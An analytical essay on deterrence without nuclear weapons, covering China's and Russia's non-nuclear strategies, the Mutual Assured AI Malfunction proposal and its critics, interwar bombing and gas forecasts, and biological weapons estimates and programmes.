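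Cunningham (2022) argued in *Strategic Substitution* that China threatens to escalate a war with precision conventional missiles, attacks on satellites and cyberattacks that disable computer networks, while keeping its nuclear weapons for retaliation. An enemy that wants to escalate further must use nuclear weapons first.

Two crises pushed China towards non-nuclear threats. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when the United States sent aircraft carriers to the area, Chinese leaders concluded that they might have to fight American forces over the island and decided to build up a conventional missile force. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called it a mistake, but many Chinese leaders believed it was deliberate. Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, told the armed forces to find more leverage urgently, and they turned to cyberattacks and later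 to anti-satellite weapons, one of which China tested in 2007. In *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*, Cunningham says China chose these weapons partly because it could acquire them much faster than it could catch up with American conventional forces. Threats to use them were also easier to believe because they are less destructive than nuclear weapons.

Cunningham argues that a non-nuclear weapon can substitute for nuclear threats only if it threatens large-scale damage that is hard to defend against and its use would cross an important threshold in a limited war. It must also share technology with nuclear forces, so that using it might start a nuclear war by accident. Some of China's missiles, for instance, can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

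That last requirement means that China's non-nuclear leverage comes partly from the risk of nuclear war. Suppose a cyberattack would do 15 units of damage. If it also adds two percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war that would do 1,000 units, the expected damage to the victim rises to 35. The attacker runs the same added risk, so it gains leverage only if it cares more about the dispute or is more willing to take risks. Two AI-armed states without nuclear weapons could threaten each other with only the 15 units.

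China has also found that these weapons can put it at risk. Its cyber units at first had wide freedom to act, but around 2010, as the country came to depend more on computer networks, its leaders began to worry about blowback and took tighter control. The United States plans to rely on large constellations of satellites instead of a few elaborate ones, which will make China's anti-satellite weapons less effective. Cunningham concedes that no serious crisis has tested the approach, and that it leaves the enemy able to go on fighting or to make nuclear threats.

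Kania (2025), reviewing the book in *The Logic of Strategic Substitution*, adds that such threats are hard to convey. For example, a government that finds Chinese malware in its utilities during a crisis may mistake a warning for the start of an attack. Kania also sees some tension between strategic substitution and China's rapid nuclear build-up. Cunningham has found little evidence that China is embracing nuclear first use, and attributes the build-up mainly to changes in who influences nuclear policy in Beijing. Even so, the build-up is hard to reconcile with a belief that the substitutes are enough.

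Cunningham expects AI to affect all of China's forces but does not count it as a substitute, because it is a general-purpose technology. If AI gave China a large advantage on the conventional battlefield, its leaders might stop relying on substitution and plan to win outright. Cunningham now finds drones a more plausible substitute than before, partly because of Operation Spider's Web, in which Ukraine attacked Russia's nuclear bombers with dozens of small, cheap drones.

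### Russia's non-nuclear deterrence

Russia has written the idea into official policy. In its 2000 military doctrine, at a time of military weakness, it relied on nuclear weapons to deter every kind of threat, including conventional ones. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, the 2010 doctrine set stricter conditions for nuclear use and introduced "strategic deterrence", a broad term for military and non-military pressure in peace and war. The next version (Russian Federation, 2014) defined a "system of non-nuclear deterrence" as foreign-policy, military and technical measures to prevent aggression "through non-nuclear means". The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Signs New Military Doctrine* treats this definition as the most intriguing change in the document.

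The doctrine also provides for the use of precision weapons as part of strategic deterrence, and the Carnegie Endowment (2015) noted that this could be read in two ways. Russia might fire the weapons during a regional war to keep it from growing, or it might be offering them as an alternative to nuclear deterrence. In the Chatham House paper *Russia and strategic non-nuclear deterrence*, Akimenko (2021) found that Russian thinking had shifted towards non-nuclear deterrence while the government continued to develop nuclear weapons.

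Russia's premise resembles China's. According to Chatham House, Russian strategists think a threat to use nuclear weapons early in a war is not credible, so Russia needs conventional weapons that could have a similar deterrent effect. These weapons would inflict "unacceptable" damage in a single strike or a group of strikes, and so change the enemy's estimate of what it stands to gain and lose. But Russia, unlike China, reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first if a conventional attack endangers the state's existence, so its non-nuclear forces add a step before nuclear use rather than replace it. Russian analysts also complain, according to Chatham House, that destroying one critically important target takes too many missiles.

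The war in Ukraine has publicly tested the policy. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2024), citing an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reports that President Putin later claimed a strike combining Oreshniks with other non-nuclear weapons would be "comparable in power to the use of nuclear weapons". The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found that the missile was inaccurate and found no evidence of substantial damage in Dnipro.

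By September 2026 Russia had fired its Oreshnik missile at Ukraine three times. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*, reports that a member of the Russian parliament's defence committee was threatening a fourth strike in revenge for a Ukrainian naval drone attack on Sochi. The first three strikes evidently did not deter that attack. Ukraine is hard to deter, however, because a country already fighting for its survival has less to lose by provoking its enemy. Russia may also care more about deterring NATO than about deterring Ukraine.

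Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, writes that the Oreshnik can carry up to six nuclear warheads, and much of the fear it causes may therefore have little to do with its conventional payload. Ifri (2025), a French research institute, judges that Russian deterrence in Ukraine suffered from long-standing problems and from vulnerabilities that analysts had anticipated.

### Restraint without retaliation

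A government may also hold back for reasons that have nothing to do with its enemy's weapons. In a 2017 article on cyberspace, the American political scientist Joseph Nye added two sources of restraint to punishment and denial. One is entanglement, meaning that two countries depend on each other so much that an attack would also hurt the attacker. The other is norms, which make some attacks costly to a government's reputation. (Kania uses "entanglement" for something different, the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces.)

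Both add a cost, *L*, that the attacker pays without any retaliation, so the condition becomes

*p* × *C* + *L* > *G*

Suppose a state would gain 10 units from attacking a rival's banks and expects to lose 5 to retaliation, so it attacks. If it also expected to lose 6 units in trade and investment, its total loss would exceed its gain and it would not attack. Retaliation too weak to deter an attack alone can therefore deter it when combined with other losses.

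Entanglement can deter even an attacker nobody can identify, because the attacker still suffers from the lost trade, whereas a norm works only if other countries know, or strongly suspect, who broke it. The defender controls neither, and a government preparing for war has reason to reduce its dependence on the enemy beforehand, which lowers *L* when it matters most. Two AI-armed states that moved their supply chains home would be less vulnerable to economic pressure but also less deterred from attacking each other.

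### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of mutual vulnerability called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

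The paper's argument starts from superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state could speed up all its military research and might find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. The most likely route to superintelligence is what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors. Even a tenfold speed-up in AI research would fit a decade of progress into a year, so a lead of a few months could become overwhelming.

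Rivals would have reason to fear such a project whether it succeeded or failed. If the leading state kept control of its superintelligence, it could dominate them. If it lost control, the AI might endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states would not wait to find out, and would try to disable the project first. They have an escalation ladder of ways to do so:

1. Espionage against AI developers.
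2. Covert sabotage, such as degrading the computation that trains a new model.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical strikes on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI.

These threats are difficult to defend against. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and building them underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers would still be a danger. According to this argument, a state that understands this will not make the bid because it expects to lose the project before completing it.

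Under MAIM, states threaten each other's AI projects. Even a successful strike on a remote data centre might kill few people, and it would leave the rival's cities, economy and nuclear forces in place. MAIM is meant to operate alongside nuclear deterrence, and for a limited period.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff arises by default but must be maintained. They want governments to explain the escalation ladder to each other, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the opening of a war. They also want states to build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Inspections could show which facilities merely serve consumers. Controls on the sale of AI chips would keep the technology away from terrorists and reckless governments, which deterrence might not restrain. Their advice that the United States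 make advanced chips at home and depend less on Taiwan conflicts with Nye's.

### The critics and the replies

A government must notice a dangerous project before it can sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are visible but do not reveal everything that matters. Better algorithms can produce a leap with little new hardware, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less than its American rivals. Arnold adds that progress may come too fast for spies to follow and that many separate laboratories may contribute to it. Spying itself can raise tensions, partly because spies can use the same methods to steal a rival's secrets. A government might miss the signs that a rival is becoming dominant, or misread them and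 bomb a commercial cloud service.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They argue that poor visibility would push frightened states towards early attacks anyway, and that inspections would reduce that pressure. This is a fair defence of MAIM as advice. It is a weaker defence of the original paper's claim that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, because a state cannot reliably stop a rival's project that it cannot see.

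*Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, raises another problem. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to admit inspectors. But a government that needs inspectors to see whether a rival has crossed a line cannot make a precise threat about crossing it until they are admitted.

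A red line for AI is hard to draw because AI improves by degrees, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China would decide that American progress had gone too far. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems as an example of a red line. Abecassis thinks this line would leave too little time to act, and that the research leading up to it looks much like ordinary software development. Abecassis proposes earlier lines that outsiders could monitor more easily, such as the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. These would hold back advanced AI generally, along with some of its benefits.

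Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. For example, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the US power grid. But rivals may have left the grid alone for many reasons, and the vague threat is a nuclear one, which can deter despite far more doubt than a threat to slow down a computer project can.

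The critics' strongest argument is that sabotage may achieve little. Abecassis notes that developers watch a model's training closely and can return to a saved copy from before the attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild data centres or move the work elsewhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that algorithms and chips keep improving in the meantime, so the largest data centres will eventually be unnecessary.

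High stakes make this worse. Let *s* be the chance that a project survives sabotage, and *K* what it costs to build. A government that looks only at these figures will go ahead if

*s* × *G* > *K*

If superintelligence is worth 1,000 units and the project costs 50, any chance above 5 percent justifies the attempt, so saboteurs would have to succeed at least 95 percent of the time. Enormous stakes allow a doubtful threat to work in nuclear deterrence, but here they make a doubtful project attractive. The calculation leaves out the risk of losing control of the AI, which lowers *G*, and the threat of wider retaliation, which raises the cost of trying. Abecassis expects that MAIM would have to rely on wider retaliation, which would change MAIM from a threat of denial into a more dangerous threat of punishment.

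Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from a RAND analysis by Iskander Rehman and colleagues: a state that gives up a project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it has little to lose by trying. They answer that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop a determined state, because that state would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by resisting early warnings. Their goal is to delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until governments can agree on arrangements they can verify. This goal is reasonable, but much more modest than the word "assured" suggests.

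Wildeford and Delaney think that sabotage might itself be deterred. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear retaliation. The United States could also protect its projects and promise massive retaliation, which Wildeford and Delaney call risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if better security stops cyberattacks, missiles will be the only way left to sabotage a project. A mistaken belief about what a data centre was doing could then lead to a nuclear crisis. They still think deterrence deserves further study, because an unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear war.

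Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not judge MAIM by the rules of nuclear retaliation, because under MAIM states threaten to disable a project before it is finished. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In their view, MAIM therefore needs no second strike and can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. But governments in a crisis may not agree on who is defending themselves. Arnold describes how each side might strike early because it expected the other to do so, the same pressure that makes vulnerable missile forces dangerous.

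By 2026 some American specialists were calling for deterrence in the opposite direction, to protect AI projects from attack. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, who placed a national AI deterrence strategy among the ten most important priorities. The proposal combines a detailed, largely classified plan for officials with a shorter, deliberately vaguer public statement that hostile governments would face consequences such as sanctions for stealing or sabotaging American AI.

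Gekker and colleagues argue that the United States has left a gap by not saying how it would respond to an attack on its leading AI systems, most of which private companies own. American agencies can usually identify the culprit in a major cyberattack, but proving it in public is harder. They also warn that naming AI systems as strategic assets could draw attention to their value and their weakness.

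Such a policy is hard to reconcile with MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to sabotage a dangerous project. If Washington deterred such sabotage, it would protect the project that MAIM is supposed to restrain. The two could coexist if the United States tolerated interference with its own bid for dominance and punished all other attacks, but no government is likely to announce which of its projects others may sabotage.

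## The precedent of bombing and gas before 1945

The decades before 1945 provide one long historical case of mutual vulnerability without nuclear weapons. Between the world wars, European governments expected bombers to wreck their cities within days of a war starting, with high explosive and probably with gas. Quester (1966), in *Deterrence before Hiroshima*, found that people had believed aircraft could cause apocalyptic destruction almost since the first military flights, and that terms such as "balance of terror" and "tacit agreement" are older than the atomic bomb.

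### The knock-out blow

The best-known theorist of air power was the Italian general Giulio Douhet, who thought an independent air force was the surest route to victory, whatever happened on land or at sea. Writers feared a "knock-out blow", a sudden assault on cities that would make a country surrender before its army had fought. *Air Power and the Origins of Deterrence Theory before 1939* (Overy 1992) traces the idea to the First World War, which convinced many people that future wars would set whole nations against each other. Britain's Air Ministry told the Chiefs of Staff in 1928 that civilian morale was "infinitely more susceptible to collapse than that of a disciplined army".

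In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and the leading figure in the government, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". *Spectre and Spectacle* (2023) quotes what he went on to say, that the only defence was to kill "more women and children more quickly than the enemy". He was ruling out deterrence by denial and leaving only deterrence by punishment. In an unofficial national ballot in 1934–35, about 9.6 million people, nearly half the electorate, voted to abolish military aircraft.

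### Fifty casualties a ton

The Air Staff, the RAF's planners, estimated the casualties to expect from bombing. *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of Titmuss's (1950) official history of Britain's wartime social services, explains how. German aircraft dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain in the First World War and caused 4,820 casualties, 1,413 of them fatal, or 16 casualties per ton. In London, where people lived closer together, sixteen night raids caused 52 casualties per ton and two day raids caused 121. In 1924 the Air Staff settled on 50 casualties per ton for crowded areas and assumed that a third would be fatal.

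From then on, forecasting was mostly multiplication. The multiplier stayed the same while the expected weight of bombs grew:

| Date of estimate | Expected weight of attack | Casualties a day at 50 per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 100 tons on London on the first day, falling to 50 a day | 5,000, falling to 2,500 |
| 1934 | Up to 150 tons a day | 7,500 |
| 1937 | 644 tons a day, with perhaps 3,500 on the first | 32,200, with perhaps 175,000 on the first |
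| 1939 | 700 tons a day for a fortnight | 35,000 |

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, assumed a 60-day attack that might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. With the multiplier of 50 casualties per ton, that implies about 600 tons of bombs a day. The government's air-raid department later raised the multiplier to 72, based on reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona in March 1938. According to Titmuss's *The Expected Consequences*, most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew by 1937 where the figure of 50 had come from.

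British officials planned for mass casualties from bombing. The Home Office expected to bury the dead in mass graves with lime, because coffins would need too much timber. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. A committee of London psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, or three to four million cases in six months based on official casualty estimates.

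Titmuss's *Arithmetic of Stress* records that about 60,000 civilians in Britain died from enemy attack during the war. The government had expected ten times as many deaths in two months. In the big night raids of 1940–41, each ton of bombs caused 15 to 20 casualties in large cities, close to the national figure of 16 that the Air Staff had decided not to use in 1924. The Germans also dropped fewer bombs than expected. British planners thought London might receive nearly 10,000 tons in a fortnight, more than piloted aircraft dropped on it in the entire war.

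Shelters, evacuation and Germany's failure to attack at once explain some of the difference, but Titmuss also blames planners for relying uncritically on scraps of evidence and doing almost no research on what bombs do. They badly underestimated homelessness. Bombs drove 35 people from their homes for every civilian killed.

### What the fear did in 1938

Airminded's *The Shadow of the Bomber* (2005) summarizes the standard study, by the historian Uri Bialer, who found that British ministers and officials largely shared the public's fear of bombing and that this fear materially influenced defence and foreign policy. The RAF's needs came before the army's, and the army was to spend more on anti-aircraft guns than on a force to fight in Europe. Britain sought an international agreement to limit bombing until 1939, long after Germany had stopped showing interest.

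Fear of air attack peaked in September 1938, when Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Hitler take the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. Shortly before, General Sir Edmund Ironside wrote in his diary that exposing Britain to German air attack would be suicide. Bialer regards this fear and Germany's apparent lead in the air as an important cause of appeasement. Overy agrees that the fear influenced both prime ministers, but points out that on 28 September both countries would have gone to war if Germany had seized Czech territory by force. The threat made them more willing to settle, but it did not stop them from going to war a year later.

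The forecast of 600,000 deaths behind this caution was modest by nuclear standards. It was about 1.3 percent of Britain's population of about 45 million, far below the 20 to 25 percent that McNamara later thought necessary for assured destruction. Officials also feared panic and revolution, which casualty figures don't measure. Still, the episode is good evidence that a threat well short of assured destruction can affect what a great power does.

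The Munich agreement of 1938 is evidence that a threat of bombing can work even when the state making it cannot carry it out. German surveys showed that the Luftwaffe, the German air force, could not mount a serious strategic campaign against Britain in 1939. The Luftwaffe existed mainly to support the army, and its war manual forbade terror attacks on cities. British intelligence failed to discover this. VQR, an American literary magazine, quotes Laurence Kuter, then a captain in the US Army's air arm, who wrote that Germany had got its way at Munich "without the intermediate stage of death and destruction".

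British bombers did not deter Hitler. They could reach little beyond north-west Germany, and in April 1939 the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, said publicly that deliberate attacks on civilians were illegal. German officers also doubted that bombing could win a war. Hitler therefore had reason to estimate both *p* and *C* as low, while British ministers estimated both as high for a German attack. Nobody had tried a knock-out blow, so each government could keep its own theory of what one would do.

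### How restraint broke down

For the first eight months of the war, Britain and Germany did not set out to bomb each other's cities. Britain held back partly because its leaders did not want to lose the moral advantage by striking first. *The Road to Total War* (Sallagar, 1969), a RAND study of how the bombing escalated, gives other reasons for Hitler's restraint. German bombers had no good bases for attacking Britain until Germany conquered France and the Low Countries. Hitler also regarded an assault on cities as a final blow against a beaten enemy, and hoped that Britain would make peace without one. If Sallagar is right, mutual deterrence had little to do with the restraint in those months.

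Britain loosened its bombing rules in May 1940, as German armies broke through in the west and German aircraft bombed Rotterdam. The Cabinet had limited Bomber Command to purely military targets, and now also allowed targets closely related to them. Ministers seem to have believed they could stop the escalation whenever they chose. But bombers flew at night to avoid heavy losses, and their crews could rarely find a particular factory in the dark, so they gradually turned to bombing whole towns. When the Cabinet made attacking German civilian morale the main aim in 1942, it was mostly approving what crews already did.

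Germany's decision was more abrupt. Hitler had repeatedly postponed his threatened invasion of Britain and was beginning to look foolish. In late August German aircraft bombed London by accident, and the RAF raided Berlin in reply. Hitler used the Berlin raids to justify the mass attack on London that began on 7 September. Sallagar considers this an excuse and thinks Hitler wanted a way out of the invasion. He writes of the whole process that escalation "was not willed so much as it was allowed to happen".

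Sallagar also suggests why fear of the knock-out blow did not stop Britain from taking such risks. People had waited for it so long that it may have lost some of its terror. The raids themselves then reduced the fear more than the waiting had. London did not empty in panic and the government did not fall, so neither side had much reason left to believe that bombing could bring a quick victory.

### What bombing did to Germany

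The Allies then tried the theory on a far larger scale. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), whose staff of civilians and officers followed the armies into Germany, estimated that bombing had killed at least 305,000 people, wounded 780,000, made 7.5 million homeless, and destroyed or badly damaged a fifth of the country's homes.

German morale fell as people lost faith in victory and in their leaders. The Survey's investigators thought that Germans would have voted to end the war well before the surrender if they had been allowed to. But they kept working, which the Survey attributed partly to police-state control. That is a reason for caution in applying the finding to other countries, although Londoners had held out without a police state.

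Production held up even better than people did. Arms output tripled under Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in early 1942, and the city raids before autumn 1944 did not substantially slow it. Germany had begun the war with idle capacity, many factories stood at the edges of cities, and machine tools often survived when buildings collapsed. The RAF came closest to a knock-out blow in Hamburg in the summer of 1943, when it destroyed about a third of the city's houses in three nights. Speer told Hitler that more such attacks might bring a rapid end to the war. The RAF later wrecked other cities, but no later raid shook the country as much.

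Germany's economy collapsed only after the Allies defeated its fighters and then repeatedly bombed a few industries on which the others relied. Monthly output from the synthetic oil plants fell from 316,000 tons to 17,000 between spring and September 1944. The Allies raided Leuna, the largest plant, 22 times over a year, and its workers sometimes had part of it running again within days. Attacks on railways and canals then stopped deliveries of the coal that powered everything else. The Survey thought that the Allies had missed a chance by sparing the electricity system, the kind of target Russia has since attacked in Ukraine. Destroying 45 large power stations would have cut Germany's generating capacity by almost 40 percent.

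The Survey called Allied air power decisive in western Europe, although it had not worked as Douhet imagined. Bombers could help ruin an industrial state over several years if their side controlled the air. Hitler had planned a series of short campaigns, so such damage years later would have mattered little compared with the gains he expected within months.

### The gas that nobody used

British planners in 1938 assumed that gas would make up a quarter of the weight of German bombs, although they were not sure Germany would use it. Both sides built up large stocks, but the main European belligerents never used gas as a weapon against each other. SIPRI's *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971) lists its use in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and in China from 1937, where Italy and Japan faced enemies who could not retaliate with gas.

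That pattern fits fear of retaliation, and Overy regards gas as the one area where mutual deterrence visibly worked before 1945. Each side knew that the other had the weapon, could deliver it and would reply. The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* quotes Churchill's threat to use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. According to Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen*, Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, gave a more specific reason after the war, saying that the German army relied on horses to move its supplies and that a gas attack would have crippled them. The University of Texas at Austin's course page *The Military Conflict* notes that no gas mask would fit a horse.

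German leaders also misjudged their enemy. Germany had developed nerve agents, which the Allies did not have, but its intelligence service assumed that Germany was behind. History News Network's *Did Nazi scientist save Britain from Hitler's deadly gas* reports the chemist Frank Dinan's claim that Otto Ambros, a scientist close to Hitler, exaggerated the Allies' ability to retaliate. One man's advice is weak evidence for explaining so large a decision, but the intelligence failure makes the misjudgment plausible even without it. As in 1938, a threat worked partly because the other side overestimated it.

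Legro (2000), a political scientist, gives more weight to military unreadiness. When the war began, many of Germany's newest agents were not in a deliverable form, raw materials were running short, and conventional attacks were succeeding without gas. He still thinks fear of retaliation significantly influenced the armed forces. Unreadiness and easy victories explain Germany's restraint in 1940 better than in 1944, when Allied troops landed in Normandy without protection against nerve agents. By then Germany was far more vulnerable to retaliation than the Allies were. The Allies could reach almost any German city, while Germany's air generals told the Survey that they had only 80 operational aircraft to oppose the landings.

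Moral aversion is the weakest explanation for the restraint on gas warfare in the Second World War. Hitler had suffered a gas attack in 1918, but his government murdered Jews with gas on an enormous scale. Churchill told his chief military assistant that it was "absurd to consider morality" when discussing gas. Soldiers' lack of interest in gas may have mattered more than leaders' scruples. Meselson (1990), in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*, observes that armies used gas in only a few of the roughly 200 wars since 1918, and fear of a reply in kind cannot account for its absence from all the others. In Europe, fear of retaliation was probably the strongest restraint after 1941, but the armies also had little desire to use gas.

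Restraint on gas was also easier to maintain because any use of it would have been an unmistakable breach, whereas a bomb aimed at a factory differs only by degree from one aimed at the streets around it, which is how Bomber Command moved gradually from one to the other. But fear of gas deterred little except gas itself, and did not prevent the war or the bombing of cities.

Since neither side dropped gas on the other's cities, nobody learned whether the forecasts for gas were as wrong as those for high explosive. A state that relied on an untried pathogen or drone swarm would also be relying on untested forecasts. Its threat might restrain an enemy for years, but the first attack could do less damage than forecast, and the enemy would then have much less to fear from a second. Nuclear deterrence had a firmer basis because, as Overy points out, it drew on evidence of what bombers had done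 to Hamburg, Dresden and Hiroshima.

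## How much damage biological weapons could do, and why states built them

Forecasters of biological attack have much less evidence than British planners had in the 1930s, when they could draw on the bombing records of one war. Nobody has successfully attacked a large modern city with a pathogen, and the cases on record killed few people by the standards of strategic bombing. *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, puts the civilian toll of Japan's plague attacks on Chinese cities around the Second World War at about 700, although later historians have given much higher figures. An accidental anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union killed at least 66 people in 1979, and anthrax letters killed five Americans in 2001. The larger death tolls cited in the debate mostly come from models.

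### What the estimates assume

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated how many people different weapons would each kill in a single attack on an unprotected city. For each weapon, it estimated the area within which people would die and multiplied that by a population density of 3,000 to 10,000 people per square kilometre. For anthrax and nerve gas, it did this for three kinds of weather.

| Single attack on an unprotected city | Estimated deaths |
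|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb | 23,000–80,000 |
| One-megaton hydrogen bomb | 570,000–1,900,000 |
| Nerve gas, weather least favourable to the attacker | 300–700 |
| Nerve gas, weather most favourable | 3,000–8,000 |
| Anthrax, weather least favourable | 130,000–460,000 |
| Anthrax, middle case | 420,000–1,400,000 |
| Anthrax, weather most favourable | 1,000,000–3,000,000 |

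In the middle case, the lethal area for anthrax is 140 square kilometres, which means 420,000 or 1.4 million deaths, depending on which of the two population densities is used. Density alone makes the top of each range about three times the bottom. Weather changes the figures by roughly another factor of seven, so the highest figure for anthrax is 23 times the lowest. The one-page summary in Brookings' *Comparing Lethal Areas of Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear Weapons* (2016) gives only the middle case, which leaves out most of that spread.

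All the anthrax figures also assume that the attack works efficiently and that nobody has warning, shelter or treatment. The Office of Technology Assessment called its assumptions "somewhat arbitrary". Its nuclear figures are incomplete too, because it assumed explosions high enough to produce little deadly fallout. Older studies are hard to compare with these figures. Koblentz cites a 1970 World Health Organization (WHO) estimate of 200,000 casualties from an anthrax attack on a medium-sized city, but casualties include people who fall ill and recover.

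McNamara's first standard was 55 million Soviet dead. Reaching it would take about 19 successful anthrax attacks on separate cities at the highest estimate of deaths per attack, and more than 400 at the lowest. The standard also required destroying most of the enemy's industry, and anthrax would leave factories and power stations standing, though perhaps without workers and in need of decontamination.

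Anthrax therefore falls short of McNamara's standard, though nobody can say by how much. It might still meet a lower one. Fear of 600,000 deaths over 60 days influenced British policy in 1938, and one anthrax attack in the middle case might kill that many. Damage on that scale could deter many acts, provided that the attack succeeded and that the enemy expected it to.

### Diseases that spread

Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so it kills only people exposed in the attack. A contagious pathogen is a self-propagating weapon, meaning that it spreads from target to target without further action by its user. Its toll depends mostly on what happens after the attack.

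If each infected person infects *R* others, one case leads to *R*ⁿ new cases in the *n*th round of infection. In the tenth round, an *R* of 2 gives 1,024 new cases, while an *R* of 1.2 gives about six. If *R* is below 1, the outbreak dies out. *R* depends on the pathogen and on whether people stay at home, which governments close schools, and how quickly doctors notice the outbreak. A small error in predicting how people will behave can therefore make a forecast wrong by a factor of more than 100.

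COVID-19 is a modern benchmark for the damage a pandemic can do. The WHO estimated that it caused 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, including people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed. That was about 0.2 percent of the world's population, a hundredth of the share required by McNamara's later yardstick. The economic damage was proportionately much greater. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund projected that the world would lose $13.8 trillion in output by 2024. Much of that loss came from measures that people and governments took to avoid infection, so a pathogen can do heavy economic damage without destroying factories.

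Governments withstood a loss of this size, and Russia invaded Ukraine about two years into the pandemic. This is only weak evidence that threatening a pandemic would fail to deter an attack, because Russia's leaders could not have avoided COVID-19 by not invading, whereas a government threatened with a pandemic can avoid it by not attacking. Pandemics can also be deadlier than COVID-19. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3 percent of the world's population, and an engineered pathogen could be worse.

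Strategists have to ask whether a government could count on a non-contagious agent to do enough harm, but the harder question with a contagious agent is whether any government would carry out the threat, since the disease would probably reach its own people. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, might threaten nearly everyone. A government's reluctance to use a contagious agent also weakens Martin's argument, which relies on a small chance of terrible retaliation.

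### The American and British programmes

The United States began its biological weapons programme during the Second World War because it feared that Germany or Japan might have such weapons and wanted to be able to reply in kind. The programme employed about 3,900 people at its wartime peak. In 1956 the Eisenhower administration dropped the rule that the United States would use these weapons only in retaliation. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration looked for weapons that would make soldiers ill without killing them, for use in wars too small for nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that a full range of chemical and biological weapons would cost $4 billion.

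The purpose of biological weapons kept changing because nuclear weapons already served the most important one, threatening the Soviet Union with destruction. That left biological weapons with lesser roles, in retaliation for a biological attack or in limited wars where nuclear use seemed excessive.

Britain's programme followed a similar course on a smaller scale. It started in 1940 as insurance against a German attack, and the only weapon it stockpiled during the war was meant for German livestock. Soon after the war, British military chiefs gave biological research the same priority as atomic research. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952 and gave up offensive biological work later in the decade. The timing suggests that Britain saw biological weapons as a possible substitute for the atomic bomb until it had one, although being short of money may also have influenced the decision.

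### Why Nixon gave them up

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive programme, whatever other countries did, and keep only defensive research. The stated reason was that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Officials also doubted that the weapons had much military use.

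Nixon was blunter in private, telling his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would never use germs, so they were no good as a deterrent, and that if anyone used them on Americans, "we'll nuke 'em". On this view, the United States gave up nothing it needed, because it could punish a biological attack with nuclear weapons, just as it could any other attack.

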